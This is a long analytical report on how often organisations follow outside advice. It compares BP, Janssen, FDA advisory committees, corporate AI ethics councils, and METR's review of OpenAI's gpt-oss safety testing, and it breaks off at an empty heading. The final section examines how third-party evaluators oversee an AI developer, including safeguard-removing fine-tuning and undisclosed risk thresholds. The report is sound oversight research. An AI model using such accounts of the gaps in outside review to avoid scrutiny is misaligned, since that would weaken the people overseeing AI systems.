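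Some of the later follow-up was compulsory. BP (2016) reported to the US Environmental Protection Agency on its compliance during 2015 with an agreement between them. The report covers process safety and coordination with the monitors appointed under BP's plea agreement, and attaches the findings of the agency's independent auditor. Changes BP made under this arrangement are weak evidence of how it treats advice it is free to refuse.

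If an auditor confirmed that BP had completed all 25 items, that would be good evidence that BP had changed its equipment and procedures, but it would not show how much safer drilling had become. Five years without a major accident would not show much either, because such accidents are rare even without reforms. If a company has a 2% chance of a major accident each year, it has about a 90% chance of avoiding one for five years. If reforms halve the yearly risk to 1%, that chance rises only to about 95%.

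Leading indicators are more useful because they produce data every month. For example, an auditor could check how many safety valves fail when tested. The Baker Panel had good reason to ask for this kind of impact data, which the Oversight Board has struggled to get from Meta.

A recommendation's closing date can also be misleading. The CSB made one of the 16 recommendations from its Deepwater Horizon investigation to the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, in June 2014 and closed it in June 2025, again as an acceptable alternative. The institute may have made the change long before then, or the hazard may have persisted for most of the 11 years.

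### Janssen's committee on unapproved drugs

Seriously ill patients who have run out of approved treatments sometimes ask a drug company for one still in trials. This is called *compassionate use*. In 2015 Johnson & Johnson's drug business, Janssen, expected many requests for daratumumab, a treatment for the bone marrow cancer multiple myeloma, and had little to spare. The company asked Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at New York University, for help, and he set up and chaired the Compassionate Use Advisory Committee.

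*A Pilot Experiment in Responding to Individual Patient Requests for Compassionate Use* (Caplan, Bateman-House and Waldstreicher, 2019) describes a committee that advised Janssen on these requests. A patient's doctor applied to Janssen, whose physicians first screened out patients who faced too much risk, had other treatments available or could join a trial. The committee received the remaining requests with the patient's identity, nationality and gender removed. Each week a physician, an ethicist and a patient advocate voted on them. Janssen kept legal responsibility for the final decision but promised to explain to the committee any departure from its advice.

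| Stage, July 2015 to January 2017 | Requests |
|---|---|
| Janssen considered | 324 |
| Janssen screened out | 144 |
| Committee reviewed | 180 |
| Committee recommended approving | 163 |
| Janssen approved | 165 |

Janssen followed the committee's advice in 178 of 180 cases, or 99%. It approved all 163 requests that the committee supported. It also approved two that the committee had initially rejected, after the patients' doctors sent more medical information that brought the requests within the committee's guidelines.

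Johnson & Johnson's *The Compassionate Use Advisory Committee* gives the same totals. When the company announced the programme's expansion, it said it had approved 100% of the requests the committee recommended. That figure is accurate but leaves out the requests the committee advised against.

The 99% agreement rate is weaker evidence of the committee's influence than it appears, because Janssen could have matched the committee 91% of the time by approving every request it forwarded without reading the advice. The 17 requests that the committee did not support are more informative, and Janssen turned down 15 of them (88%). But Janssen gave up nothing by refusing them, since it was giving the drug away and had a limited supply at first. The committee also received weekly supply reports, so it was unlikely to recommend more than Janssen could provide.

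Janssen had other reasons to agree. In *A Pioneering Industry-Academia Collaboration Celebrates 10 Years*, MacCracken, Kearns and Caplan recall the intense public pressure on another company over a patient named Josh Hardy, whose doctor had asked for an unapproved drug. A company that can point to an independent committee is better protected against such pressure. MacCracken and colleagues acknowledge that some observers wondered whether Johnson & Johnson was handing off responsibility for reasons of liability or appearance. Even if it was, patients' access to the drug still depended on the committee's votes.

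The committee also had no say over the 144 requests that Janssen screened out, including 62 that failed because the balance of benefit and risk was unfavourable or unknown. The committee might well have disagreed with Janssen about some of those.

Johnson & Johnson still funds the committee, according to NYU Langone Health's *Section of Medical Ethics Compassionate Use Advisory Committee*, and the members are free to publish about it because the university treats the collaboration as research. The company now handles ordinary requests itself and consults the committee only on unusual or novel ones, but it also requires a committee review when planning access to each new drug. The committee may therefore have gained influence while making fewer recommendations, since one criterion agreed at the start can settle hundreds of later requests.

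### Committees that advise on stopping a trial

In many drug trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is receiving the new treatment. The *sponsor*, usually the company developing the drug, does not see how the groups compare while the trial is running. A *data monitoring committee* of outside specialists reviews that comparison at intervals and advises the sponsor to continue, change or stop the trial.

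The sponsor can reject the committee's advice, but the committee has seen results that the sponsor has not. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the committee has a great deal of real authority but no formal authority. If the sponsor insisted on seeing the results before deciding, it could also damage the trial, because people who know which treatment is ahead may run the rest of it differently.

BioSpace's *FDA's end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow restart'* reports that a late-stage trial of AstraZeneca's drug Truqap in prostate cancer recently ended after an outside data board found that it would probably fail on both of its main measures. The advice was probably easy to follow, because continuing a trial that is likely to fail costs money. Sponsors face a harder choice when a committee wants to stop a trial they expect to succeed, or to continue one they can no longer afford.

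A single case is not enough to estimate how often sponsors depart from the advice. Even a large count could mislead, because committees usually recommend continuing as planned. If committees recommended continuing 38 times and stopping twice, sponsors who ignored only the two recommendations to stop would still have followed 95% of the advice. A useful rate would cover only recommendations to stop or change a trial, which are hard to collect because the committees advise in confidence.

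### The FDA's advisory committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a drug. It can first ask a committee of outside experts, who usually discuss the evidence in public and vote. These committees advise a government agency rather than a company, so their record is only a comparison. But the FDA can reject their advice, and researchers have counted how often it has over many years.

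*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examined advisory committee votes on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. By November 30, 2022, the FDA's actions matched 262 of the 298 assessable votes, or 88%. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* reports a similar result, with 75 matches in 88 meetings (85%).

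The split between favourable and unfavourable votes depends heavily on when someone checks. Daval and colleagues checked votes on new drugs twice:

| Date of check | Votes for approval followed | Votes against approval followed | All votes followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year after each vote | 127 of 149 (85%) | 58 of 66 (88%) | 185 of 215 (86%) |
| November 30, 2022 | 142 of 147 (97%) | 40 of 60 (67%) | 182 of 207 (88%) |

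The later check excludes eight votes that were replaced by a second vote on the same drug. The percentages move in opposite directions because late FDA approvals raise the rate of agreement with yes votes and lower it with no votes.

When the FDA approves a drug long after its advisers voted against it, the agency may be responding to new evidence rather than overruling them. Among drugs that it eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one, long enough for a company to have produced new evidence. The FDA rarely asked the committee to look at such evidence, so nobody knows how many advisers would have changed their minds.

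The one-year figures are therefore the fairer measure of how the agency treats new advice. By that measure, it appears to follow both kinds of vote about equally often.

The FDA has sometimes clearly refused its committees' advice. Committees voted that it should delay approving the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib until trial results were available, but it approved both without waiting. The agency also went against its committees in three of 26 votes on safety measures, such as warnings or withdrawals, each time declining to take a step the committee wanted.

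Agreement between the advisers and the agency also does not prove that the advisers influenced it. Daval and colleagues point out that the advisers may persuade the agency, or may only predict what it was already going to do. The agency might also organise a committee in a way that favours the answer it wants. About half of the voters from 2017 to 2021 were temporary members. Their majority matched the agency's action at 87.5% of meetings, compared with 80.7% for permanent members, but this gap could easily be due to chance.

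### The FDA's record since 2025

The FDA went against its advisory committees after three of seven meetings in 2025, or 43%, compared with 16% from 2020 to 2024, according to the investment bank Jefferies. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* lists the three cases. The agency approved Zusduri and Blenrep after negative votes and rejected SI-6603 after a positive one.

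The drop in agreement may be real, but seven votes alone are too few to establish it. If the true rate of disagreement had stayed at 16%, there would still have been about a 9% chance of three or more disagreements.

The FDA held 14 advisory meetings on all subjects in 2025, down from 38 in 2024, according to the National Center for Health Research's *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*. It held none on a drug application between July 2025 and the end of April 2026. In September 2025, George Tidmarsh, then head of its drug centre, said of such meetings, "I don't think they're needed."

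Committees have voted on products again since then. In June 2026, one committee unanimously supported a Moderna flu vaccine that the FDA had declined to review earlier in the year (Alvarado, 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*). In July, another voted against Capricor's cell therapy for heart disease caused by Duchenne muscular dystrophy (Fidler, 2026, *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*).

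### Why a single question may fare better than a list

The FDA must approve or reject a drug, and following its advisory committee is no more work than ignoring it. But a company that receives a list of reforms can fail to follow it by doing nothing. The textile firms in India did not make some profitable changes partly because their directors were short of time, and a programme like the Baker Panel's needs years of money and attention.

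A refusal is also easier to see when the advice is yes or no, because anyone can compare a committee's vote with the agency's decision. The FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after a near-unanimous vote against it. Daval and colleagues argue that the controversy showed how overruling advisers without adequate justification can harm an agency's reputation. In the rule for refusals, *p* was close to 1 in this case. By contrast, if a company says it has strengthened accountability, few outsiders can contradict it.

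Advisers also have an advantage when they speak before a decision, because the company can follow their advice without admitting a mistake. The Oversight Board criticised Meta's January 2025 overhaul after the company had already decided on it.

Part of the gap in the rates exists because an agency can match a yes-or-no vote without following it. An agency that ignored its advisers and tossed a coin would match about half of their votes. One that approved every new drug would have matched 147 of the 207 votes in Daval and colleagues' later check, or 71%. A company would not build a refinery auditing system by chance, so 88% agreement on yes-or-no votes is not twice as good as 44% implementation of a reform list.

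Yes-or-no questions lose some detail. In *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members*, Greenberg, Hopen and colleagues (2025) read 990 explanations that members of the FDA's cancer committee gave for their votes between 2008 and 2022. Members described some difficulty choosing in 92 of them (9.3%). One said, "It was 51-49 in my head". Members had trouble with about 4% of votes when the FDA asked directly whether it should approve a drug, but with about 19% when it asked whether to withdraw or keep an approved use. The format therefore works for most votes, provided the question is worded well.

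### How well the explanation fits

Janssen's 99% and the FDA's 88% are consistent with the idea that advice on a single question is followed more often, as is the much lower verified rate for the Oversight Board's policy advice. But shareholder proposals also ask for a single change and end in a yes-or-no vote, and boards implemented only 31% of the winning ones within a year. The directors had not asked for the advice, had usually opposed it, and could leave things as they were. Whether a decision is pending and the decision maker wants an answer therefore seems to matter more than the yes-or-no format.

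BP accepted all ten of the Baker Panel's recommendations, so a broad list doesn't always deter a company from agreeing, though refusing would have been very damaging after 15 deaths and with investigators watching. A broad list does make it harder to judge later whether the company has done what it promised.

The FDA's experience in 2025 suggests that a good format cannot make up for a decision maker's loss of interest in the advice. The agency's advisory committees voted much as before, but its leaders doubted that the committees were needed.

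These comparisons cannot separate the effect of the format from the effects of the stakes and the people involved. A company with many similar sites could test the format. An oil company, for example, might give half of its refinery units a general recommendation to complete overdue inspections. At the other half, it would ask an outside engineer before each restart after maintenance whether the unit was ready, but could restart it whatever the answer. After two years, an auditor would count the overdue inspections in both groups.

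A company that adopted the second arrangement would also have to publish how often it asked its reviewers for advice. Daval and colleagues cite earlier research showing that FDA advisory committees reviewed over half of new drugs before approval in 2010 but only 6% in 2021. The FDA's rate of agreement with its committees stayed high throughout, even though it was consulting them on far fewer drugs.

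## Ethics and expert councils case by case

The FDA's committees vote on a stated question on a known date, so researchers can count how often the agency agrees with them. Technology companies' ethics councils seldom leave such a record, so most of what outsiders know about them comes from a few published reports, a resignation letter, lawsuits and leaks.

### Axon and face recognition

Axon makes Taser stun guns and body cameras for the police. In 2018 it set up an AI ethics board of outside specialists. In its first report, in June 2019, the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, because the technology was not reliable enough and did not work equally well across races and genders. Axon replied publicly the same day that it would not sell face matching on its cameras "at this time".

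This is a very clear case of acceptance. The request was specific, Axon answered promptly, and police departments could see the outcome. But Axon also mentioned technical obstacles to running face recognition on a body camera, and it had no such product on sale. It probably lost little by following the advice, because it gave up only a possible future business.

The phrase "at this time" proved important in December 2025, when the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, had begun testing Axon cameras that compared faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had served on the ethics board, worried that Axon was moving ahead without enough public debate or outside vetting. Anyone who recorded the recommendation as implemented in 2020 would have had to change that to a partial reversal in 2026.

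### Axon and the Taser drone

Axon and the same board discussed a Taser-armed drone for more than a year. The proposal was for a small pilot in which police would use the drone only where it might save them from firing a gun. In the spring of 2022, the board voted 8–4 to advise against even that and began writing a report to explain why.

On May 24, 2022, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On June 2, Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to station in schools, a much broader plan than the one its board had just rejected. The board had learned of the announcement only days earlier and had asked the company to hold back. It published its objections the same day.

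Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, paused the project on June 5. In a joint letter on June 6, nine members, most of the board, announced their resignations, disclosed the earlier vote, and accused Axon of bypassing its commitment to consult them. Without the dispute, outsiders might not have heard of the vote until the board finished its report.

Axon eventually paused the plan, as the board wanted, but by then civil liberties groups and the press had also heavily criticized it. Nobody can say how much of the pause was due to the board.

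### Google's council of 2019

Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on March 26, 2019. Its eight members were to meet four times that year and discuss subjects such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions.

More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, from the council over her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, declined to serve. On April 4, nine days after the announcement, Google dissolved the council, saying it could not function as intended.

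Google's council never met, so it made no recommendations and its uptake rate is undefined. The case often appears in lists of failed AI ethics boards. It is evidence about choosing members and about how easily a company can close a council, but not about how Google treats advice.

### DeepMind Health's independent reviewers

DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had a health division that built Streams, an app that warns hospital staff when a patient's kidneys may be failing. In 2016 DeepMind appointed a panel of unpaid independent reviewers, gave them a budget to commission their own checks, and let them publish an annual report.

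The first report came out in July 2017. It criticised the unclear terms on which the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had shared patient records with DeepMind, and it urged the company to involve patients and the public more. DeepMind welcomed the report and admitted that same week that it had underestimated how complex the health service and the rules on patient data were.

DeepMind made that admission on the day the UK's data protection regulator ruled that the Royal Free had broken the law in sharing about 1.6 million patients' records, so it may have been responding to the ruling rather than to the panel. DeepMind had also replaced the original agreement with a fuller contract in 2016, before the panel reported. The panel was therefore asking for some things that DeepMind was already doing under pressure from elsewhere.

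In its second report, in June 2018, the panel asked DeepMind to be clearer about its links with Alphabet and how it meant to make money. Five months later, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google. It said a panel designed for a British organisation was unlikely to suit a global one, and the panel ended. The move settled who controlled Streams, but probably not in the way the panel would have wanted, given its concern about independence.

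This council came closest of those in this section to the Oversight Board's openness, because its reviewers could publish even when nothing had gone wrong. Its two reports were too few for anyone to track what happened to their recommendations.

### Meta and cosmetic-surgery filters

In October 2019 Instagram, which Meta owns, temporarily banned camera filters that imitate the effects of cosmetic surgery. While working on a permanent policy, staff consulted outside academics and other experts on whether the filters harmed users, especially teenage girls. An internal message called the experts "nearly unanimous on the harm".

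In April 2020 Mark Zuckerberg decided to lift the ban. He pointed to demand for the filters and said he had seen no data showing they were harmful. Margaret Stewart, a vice president who had argued for keeping the ban, put her disagreement on record. Meta continued to prohibit filters that directly promote cosmetic surgery.

Outsiders know this because a group of US states sued Meta in October 2023 and quoted its internal messages in their complaint. The quotations became public that November, more than three and a half years after the decision. The states' lawyers chose them to win a case and may have left out messages more favorable to Meta. The quotations are still better evidence than a press report based on unnamed sources, because Meta can contest a misleading quotation in court.

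The experts were not a standing council, and their views on harm were partly findings rather than advice. Still, if Meta's staff described those views correctly, Meta received private advice before deciding and rejected most of it, with no public consequences at the time.

### OpenAI's council and the erotica plan

On October 14, 2025, OpenAI introduced a council of specialists in mental health, child development and the effects of technology. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes the council's role as advising the company, posing questions and helping to define healthy interactions with AI. OpenAI added, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". It promised to share the results of the work but did not commit to answering or publishing the council's recommendations.

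Within hours, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. The launch was due in December. Altman answered critics by saying that OpenAI was not the world's "moral police" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). The council had first met only the week before he announced the feature.

In January 2026 OpenAI briefed the council on the plan, and its members unanimously opposed it. They argued that erotic chats could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would get access to them. One member, referring to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned of a "sexy suicide coach". This account comes from the Wall Street Journal, as summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. OpenAI had already told the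 council that it intended to go ahead despite their concerns. Work on the feature continued after the meeting, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

The launch date had by then slipped to the first quarter of 2026. In early March OpenAI postponed it again and gave no new date. A spokesperson quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'* said the company wanted to concentrate on work that mattered to more users, such as making ChatGPT more intelligent and more personalised. OpenAI still intended to release the feature. According to The Decoder, it also acknowledged that internal concerns and technical problems had contributed to the delay.

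The Journal's article about the council came out after that postponement. The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the feature on hold indefinitely on March 26. The company now said it wanted long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* reports that OpenAI told the Financial Times there was not yet enough "empirical evidence", and that it wanted to drop "side quests" and focus on products such as coding assistants.

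In early September 2026, OpenAI had neither set a launch date for the feature nor formally cancelled it, and ChatGPT still restricted explicit content, according to the Brazilian news report *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (Crítica, 2026).

It is unclear whether OpenAI followed the council's advice, because press accounts describe warnings and opposition but don't quote a recommendation. OpenAI has not agreed to rule out erotica for good, but its position since March is close to what the council asked for if the council wanted a delay until there was better research and a safer age check.

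### What else could have stopped the launch

OpenAI had many other reasons to stop. The most concrete was that its age check, which estimates from a person's behaviour whether they are over 18, at one point misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had around 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate across all of them would have let about 12 million through. OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

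Some reports put the error rate at about 10% or slightly more. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes this as one in ten users misclassified, which is a different measure because it can include adults wrongly treated as children. Those errors are annoying, but only treating minors as adults exposes minors to erotica.

Engineers also struggled to build the feature. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and when engineers added sexual material to the training data, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. These problems would have delayed the launch even if the whole council had supported it.

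Employees questioned whether erotica fitted OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, and one senior employee left over the issue. Some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside". They had just seen a scandal at xAI over its Grok chatbot generating sexual images of real people, including children. OpenAI also faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and had listed the lawsuits among the main risks to its business.

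Journalists who weighed these causes mostly ranked the investors or the staff first. The Next Web suggested that the investors' objection may have been decisive, and heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* suggested the same of investors and internal resistance together. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) did not mention the council. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* listed the council's opposition among several pressures. Most of this reporting draws on the same two newspaper investigations, which relied heavily on unnamed sources, so the number of articles adds little evidence.

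The timing also makes it less likely that the council was the main reason for the indefinite hold. Its members objected in January, but OpenAI continued with the erotica feature for about two months. In the same week as the hold, OpenAI closed its video app Sora, which used a lot of computing power relative to its revenue. The company was cutting other side projects, so it might have shelved the erotica feature even without the council's advice.

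The best evidence for the council's influence is the reason OpenAI gave at the end of March, which was that it wanted more research on emotional attachment. Emotional attachment had been one of the council's two main objections, and OpenAI had not mentioned it in its public statement at the start of the month. But employees had raised similar worries, and wanting more research is also a less embarrassing explanation than admitting that investors disliked the plan.

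By the rule for refusals, the advice had also become cheaper to follow. Altman had suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue. By March the expected revenue looked small, the engineering difficult and the legal risk larger, so dropping the feature may have had no net cost. The council probably added to the case against the launch, but there is no good evidence that it changed the outcome.

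### The advice OpenAI says it took

OpenAI says that before it formed the council, it consulted individual future members on which parental controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager seemed to be in distress. It says their feedback helped shape the tone of those messages.

The council also contributed to a feature that lets adults name someone for ChatGPT to notify if they may need support. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced the feature in February and said the company had worked closely on it with experts from the council and a network of physicians. When the feature was released, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* described it as "informed by" both groups and also credited the American Psychological Association and other organisations.

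These are probably real examples of influence, but OpenAI chose them and has not published the council's advice. The council may have proposed, improved or only approved each feature. None of the features required OpenAI to abandon a product it had promised.

Companies can also act on advice long after setting it aside. A study that OpenAI carried out with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led to the idea of prompting people to take a break during very long chats. Some at the company thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and OpenAI did not take up the idea for months, until reports emerged of severe effects on some users, according to *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. A count made after 60 days would have recorded the suggestion as ignored. It came from joint research rather than a council, but the same could easily happen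 with a council's advice.

### Why these cases give no rate

Four of the cases involved advice about whether to offer a particular product or feature, so it is tempting to count them.

| Advice | Company's first decision afterwards | A few months later |
|---|---|---|
| Axon: no face recognition on body cameras | Followed | Followed |
| Axon: no Taser drone pilot | Refused | Project paused |
| Meta: cosmetic-surgery filters are harmful | Mostly refused | Mostly refused |
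| OpenAI: no erotica, as reported | Refused | Feature on hold |

Companies followed the advice in one of the four cases in their first decisions, and in three of the four a few months later. If Axon's return to face recognition in 2025 counts as a reversal, the later figure falls to two. These figures can't be used to estimate how often companies follow such advice, because the four cases are known for being controversial and nobody has a list of the advice they were drawn from.

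A company that drops an idea after its council privately advises against it has no product to show and often no reason to mention the advice. When it overrules the council, someone may resign, talk to a journalist or later give evidence in court. Suppose a company follows 80 out of 100 recommendations. If outsiders hear of 5% of those it follows and 50% of those it refuses, they will know of four it followed and ten it refused, and will conclude that it follows 29% of its advice.

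If the company controls the news, the bias can instead make it look more responsive than it is. Suppose it follows only 20 out of 100 pieces of advice and announces half of those 20, while 5% of its refusals leak. Outsiders then see ten successes and four refusals, an apparent rate of 71%, so it looks much better than the more responsive company. OpenAI's announcements about its council and the leak about erotica show both processes at one company, and nobody outside knows how much advice was neither announced nor leaked.

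### Timing and publicity

In these cases too, advice was more likely to be followed when it came before a decision. Axon's board gave its advice on face recognition before the company had a product or a promise to defend, and Axon agreed at once. OpenAI's council gave its advice after the chief executive had publicly announced the feature.

Getting advice early doesn't ensure that a company will follow it. Meta heard from its experts on filters, and Axon from its ethics board on drones, before deciding, and both companies rejected the advice. Zuckerberg could see that people wanted the filters, and Axon wanted to offer an answer to school shootings while the country was looking for one. What each company would have given up by agreeing probably mattered more than when the advice came.

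The cases fit the idea that publicity makes it harder for companies to refuse advice, but they don't prove it. Meta refused advice that stayed secret for years. Axon reversed itself within three days of announcing a plan its ethics board opposed. OpenAI changed a postponement to an indefinite hold in the weeks when its council's objections became public. But in the Axon and OpenAI cases, people were also angry about the product itself, and might have been just as angry without a council.

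DeepMind Health's reviewers could publish whatever they liked, but this also did little to protect them. The company reorganised itself in a way that ended the panel.

### Resignation as a sanction

Advisers who cannot compel a company to act can still resign and explain why. A public resignation makes it almost certain that people will learn the company refused the advice, and it probably increases the damage to the company. Resigning works best when many members leave together, as at Axon, because a company can replace one person without attracting much attention. Acquisti's withdrawal alone, for example, did not end Google's council.

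The threat of resignations may have contributed to Axon's pause, even though the nine members published their letter the day after the company announced it. Smith's statement already expressed regret that some members had chosen to withdraw, so the company knew the resignations were coming.

The members could use this threat only once, because leaving ended their access to Axon's plans and their chance to influence later ones. Axon set up a new advisory council with different members the same year. When Axon returned to face recognition in 2025, Friedman could only criticise it from outside. Members who stay after a company rejects their advice may therefore have a sensible reason, although the company can go on presenting them as proof of scrutiny.

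A private threat to resign that works may never become public, as with Levit's activist investors, so the known resignations are mostly those where the threat failed or came too late.

Unexplained departures from a council put little pressure on the company. Engadget counted eight members on OpenAI's council at the time of the dispute over erotica, but a later copy of OpenAI's announcement lists six, with no explanation. Outsiders cannot tell whether two people resigned in protest, left for ordinary reasons or moved to another role.

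## Outside evaluators of AI models

OpenAI has not published the advice of its well-being council, but it has described how it responded in 2025 to outside evaluators who had reviewed its testing of gpt-oss, a model it was about to release for anyone to download. One evaluator, the nonprofit METR, later published its own count, which showed that OpenAI had implemented 8 of METR's 17 recommendations, or 47%. This is the clearest count of how an AI developer responded to a list of outside recommendations.

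### The gpt-oss review

A company can't withdraw a downloadable, or *open-weight*, model once people have copies, and skilled users can retrain it to ignore its safeguards. OpenAI therefore retrained a copy of gpt-oss-120b before releasing the model in August 2025, to estimate how much it could help a malicious expert with biological and chemical weapons or with hacking. An internal OpenAI group concluded that even the retrained copy did not reach "High", a capability level at which OpenAI's safety policy calls for strong safeguards.

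OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists three outside reviewers of the method: METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. They read an early draft of OpenAI's research paper and non-public details of the training data, and could question the paper's authors for an hour. METR then made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent.

| What METR asked for | Urgent requests implemented | Other requests implemented | All |
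|---|---|---|---|
| Better ways to draw out the model's abilities | 4 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional evaluations | 1 of 1 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| A measure to reduce risk | None made | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 5 of 6 (83%) | 3 of 11 (27%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |

METR compared its six urgent requests with the paper OpenAI eventually published, so the table's entries for those requests are close to a verified record of what OpenAI implemented. OpenAI also told METR which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest.

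If urgency had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would have occurred by chance about 4% of the time. OpenAI may have prioritized the urgent requests because METR had marked them urgent, but some may have been easier to meet. For example, one urgent request was to state how much computing power, skill and data OpenAI assumed an attacker would have, which OpenAI could do by adding text to the paper.

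### Why the counts differ

METR reports that OpenAI's model card shows 9 of the 17 recommendations as adopted, one more than METR counted. However, the card has no separate figure for METR because OpenAI counted all three reviewers' recommendations together.

| Who counted | Whose recommendations | Urgent | Others | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | METR's own | 5 of 6 (83%) | 3 of 11 (27%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |
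| OpenAI | All three reviewers' | 9 of 12 (75%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 11 of 22 (50%) |

The extra recommendation is probably METR's urgent request for clear risk criteria, which OpenAI listed as adopted but METR classed as only partly addressed. OpenAI also listed the three urgent recommendations it had rejected, and none matches any of METR's six.

The two sets of totals are inconsistent. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, SecureBio and Kang made only five, yet they would have to account for six of the urgent ones. OpenAI may have merged overlapping requests and treated the result as urgent if any reviewer had marked it so. OpenAI also says it acted on 11 recommendations but lists only ten. Outsiders can't resolve these discrepancies without a numbered list that both sides accept.

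METR counted fairly generously. It had asked for graphs showing how the model's results on both biology and hacking tests improve with more computing effort. OpenAI says it added them for both subjects. METR found them for one test but still counted the request as implemented. Under a stricter count, OpenAI would have implemented 4 of the 6 urgent requests and 7 of the 17 overall (41%).

### What 14 business days left out

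OpenAI limited the reviewers to recommending additional tests or better ways of drawing out dangerous abilities. Each recommendation had to be relevant to catastrophic risk, and OpenAI had to be able to carry it out within 14 business days using data it could obtain.

The denominator therefore included neither experiments that needed two months nor advice against releasing the model. METR notes that it did not evaluate the merits of the release, which an ethics board would probably have considered the main question.

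These limits probably raised the uptake rate by keeping out the most demanding requests. If METR had also made six larger requests and OpenAI had refused them all, OpenAI would have made the same changes, but its uptake rate would have been 8 of 23, or 35%.

The deadline could also have lowered the rate. A team that can finish any one of 22 tasks in three weeks might not be able to finish all 22 in that time. Some of the less urgent requests may have gone unmet for lack of time rather than because OpenAI disagreed, as often happened at the Indian textile firms.

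METR made one suggestion for reducing risk. An earlier version of OpenAI's guidelines had invited such suggestions, but the final version did not. Excluding METR's suggestion, the rate is 8 of 16, or 50%.

### The thresholds OpenAI kept to itself

OpenAI only partly met METR's urgent request for clear criteria for when a model's abilities count as High, and for the reasons behind those criteria. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process" that considers test results, likely threats and available safeguards. But it did explain why it relied on one test, ProtocolQA, which measures whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures.

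METR raised the matter again after OpenAI published its paper. OpenAI then said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share the thresholds, why it chose them or how it registered them.

Of the six urgent requests, this one would have constrained OpenAI the most, because a company can't quietly move a published threshold when a model it wants to release falls on the wrong side of it. The other five improved the tests or the reporting but left OpenAI free to interpret the results.

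OpenAI has a reasonable case for using judgement, because test scores can be misleading. An early version of ProtocolQA overestimated what models could do, so OpenAI had to rerun them all on a corrected version. METR acknowledges that fixed thresholds are hard to maintain when new tests keep appearing. It suggests that developers could revise their thresholds regularly, provided they show the revised thresholds to the public or to outside reviewers before running the tests.

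METR published its summary on October 23, 2025, 11 weeks after the model's release. A nondisclosure agreement required it to get OpenAI's approval first. METR says it did not change its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft, and OpenAI regards unreleased drafts as confidential. The reference had been part of METR's account of how OpenAI responded to the request for clear criteria. Comparing drafts is one of the best ways to tell whether advice changed anything.

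### Three refusals with reasons

OpenAI published its reasons for rejecting three urgent recommendations, which presumably came from SecureBio or Kang:

- One was to let the model make several attempts at every test and keep the best. OpenAI had already tried this on some tests and expected little further gain from rerunning them all.
- Another was to stop using ProtocolQA to judge risk, because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI said that no other test gave the same safety signal, and that broader changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release.
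- The last was to measure how much an open model adds by answering questions that closed models refuse. OpenAI said that closed models already answered nearly all of its test questions, so the comparison would show little.

The idea of several attempts is on both OpenAI's list of adopted advice and its list of declined advice, because the company adopted it for hacking tests but declined to apply it everywhere. If the reviewers had made a single request covering both, it would have counted as partly implemented, so the uptake rate depends partly on how they divided up their advice.

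OpenAI's refusal to drop ProtocolQA is harder to interpret, because without the thresholds, outsiders can't tell whether it made the company's standards stricter or looser. METR points out that o3, an earlier OpenAI model close to the High level, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests and fallen short only on ProtocolQA. If OpenAI required a model to pass every test before calling it High, keeping ProtocolQA made that label less likely. Dropping it might have made no difference, though, since o3 also fell short of experts on a newer test that OpenAI added.

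By OpenAI's totals, it also passed over eight less urgent recommendations, for which the card gives no reasons.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

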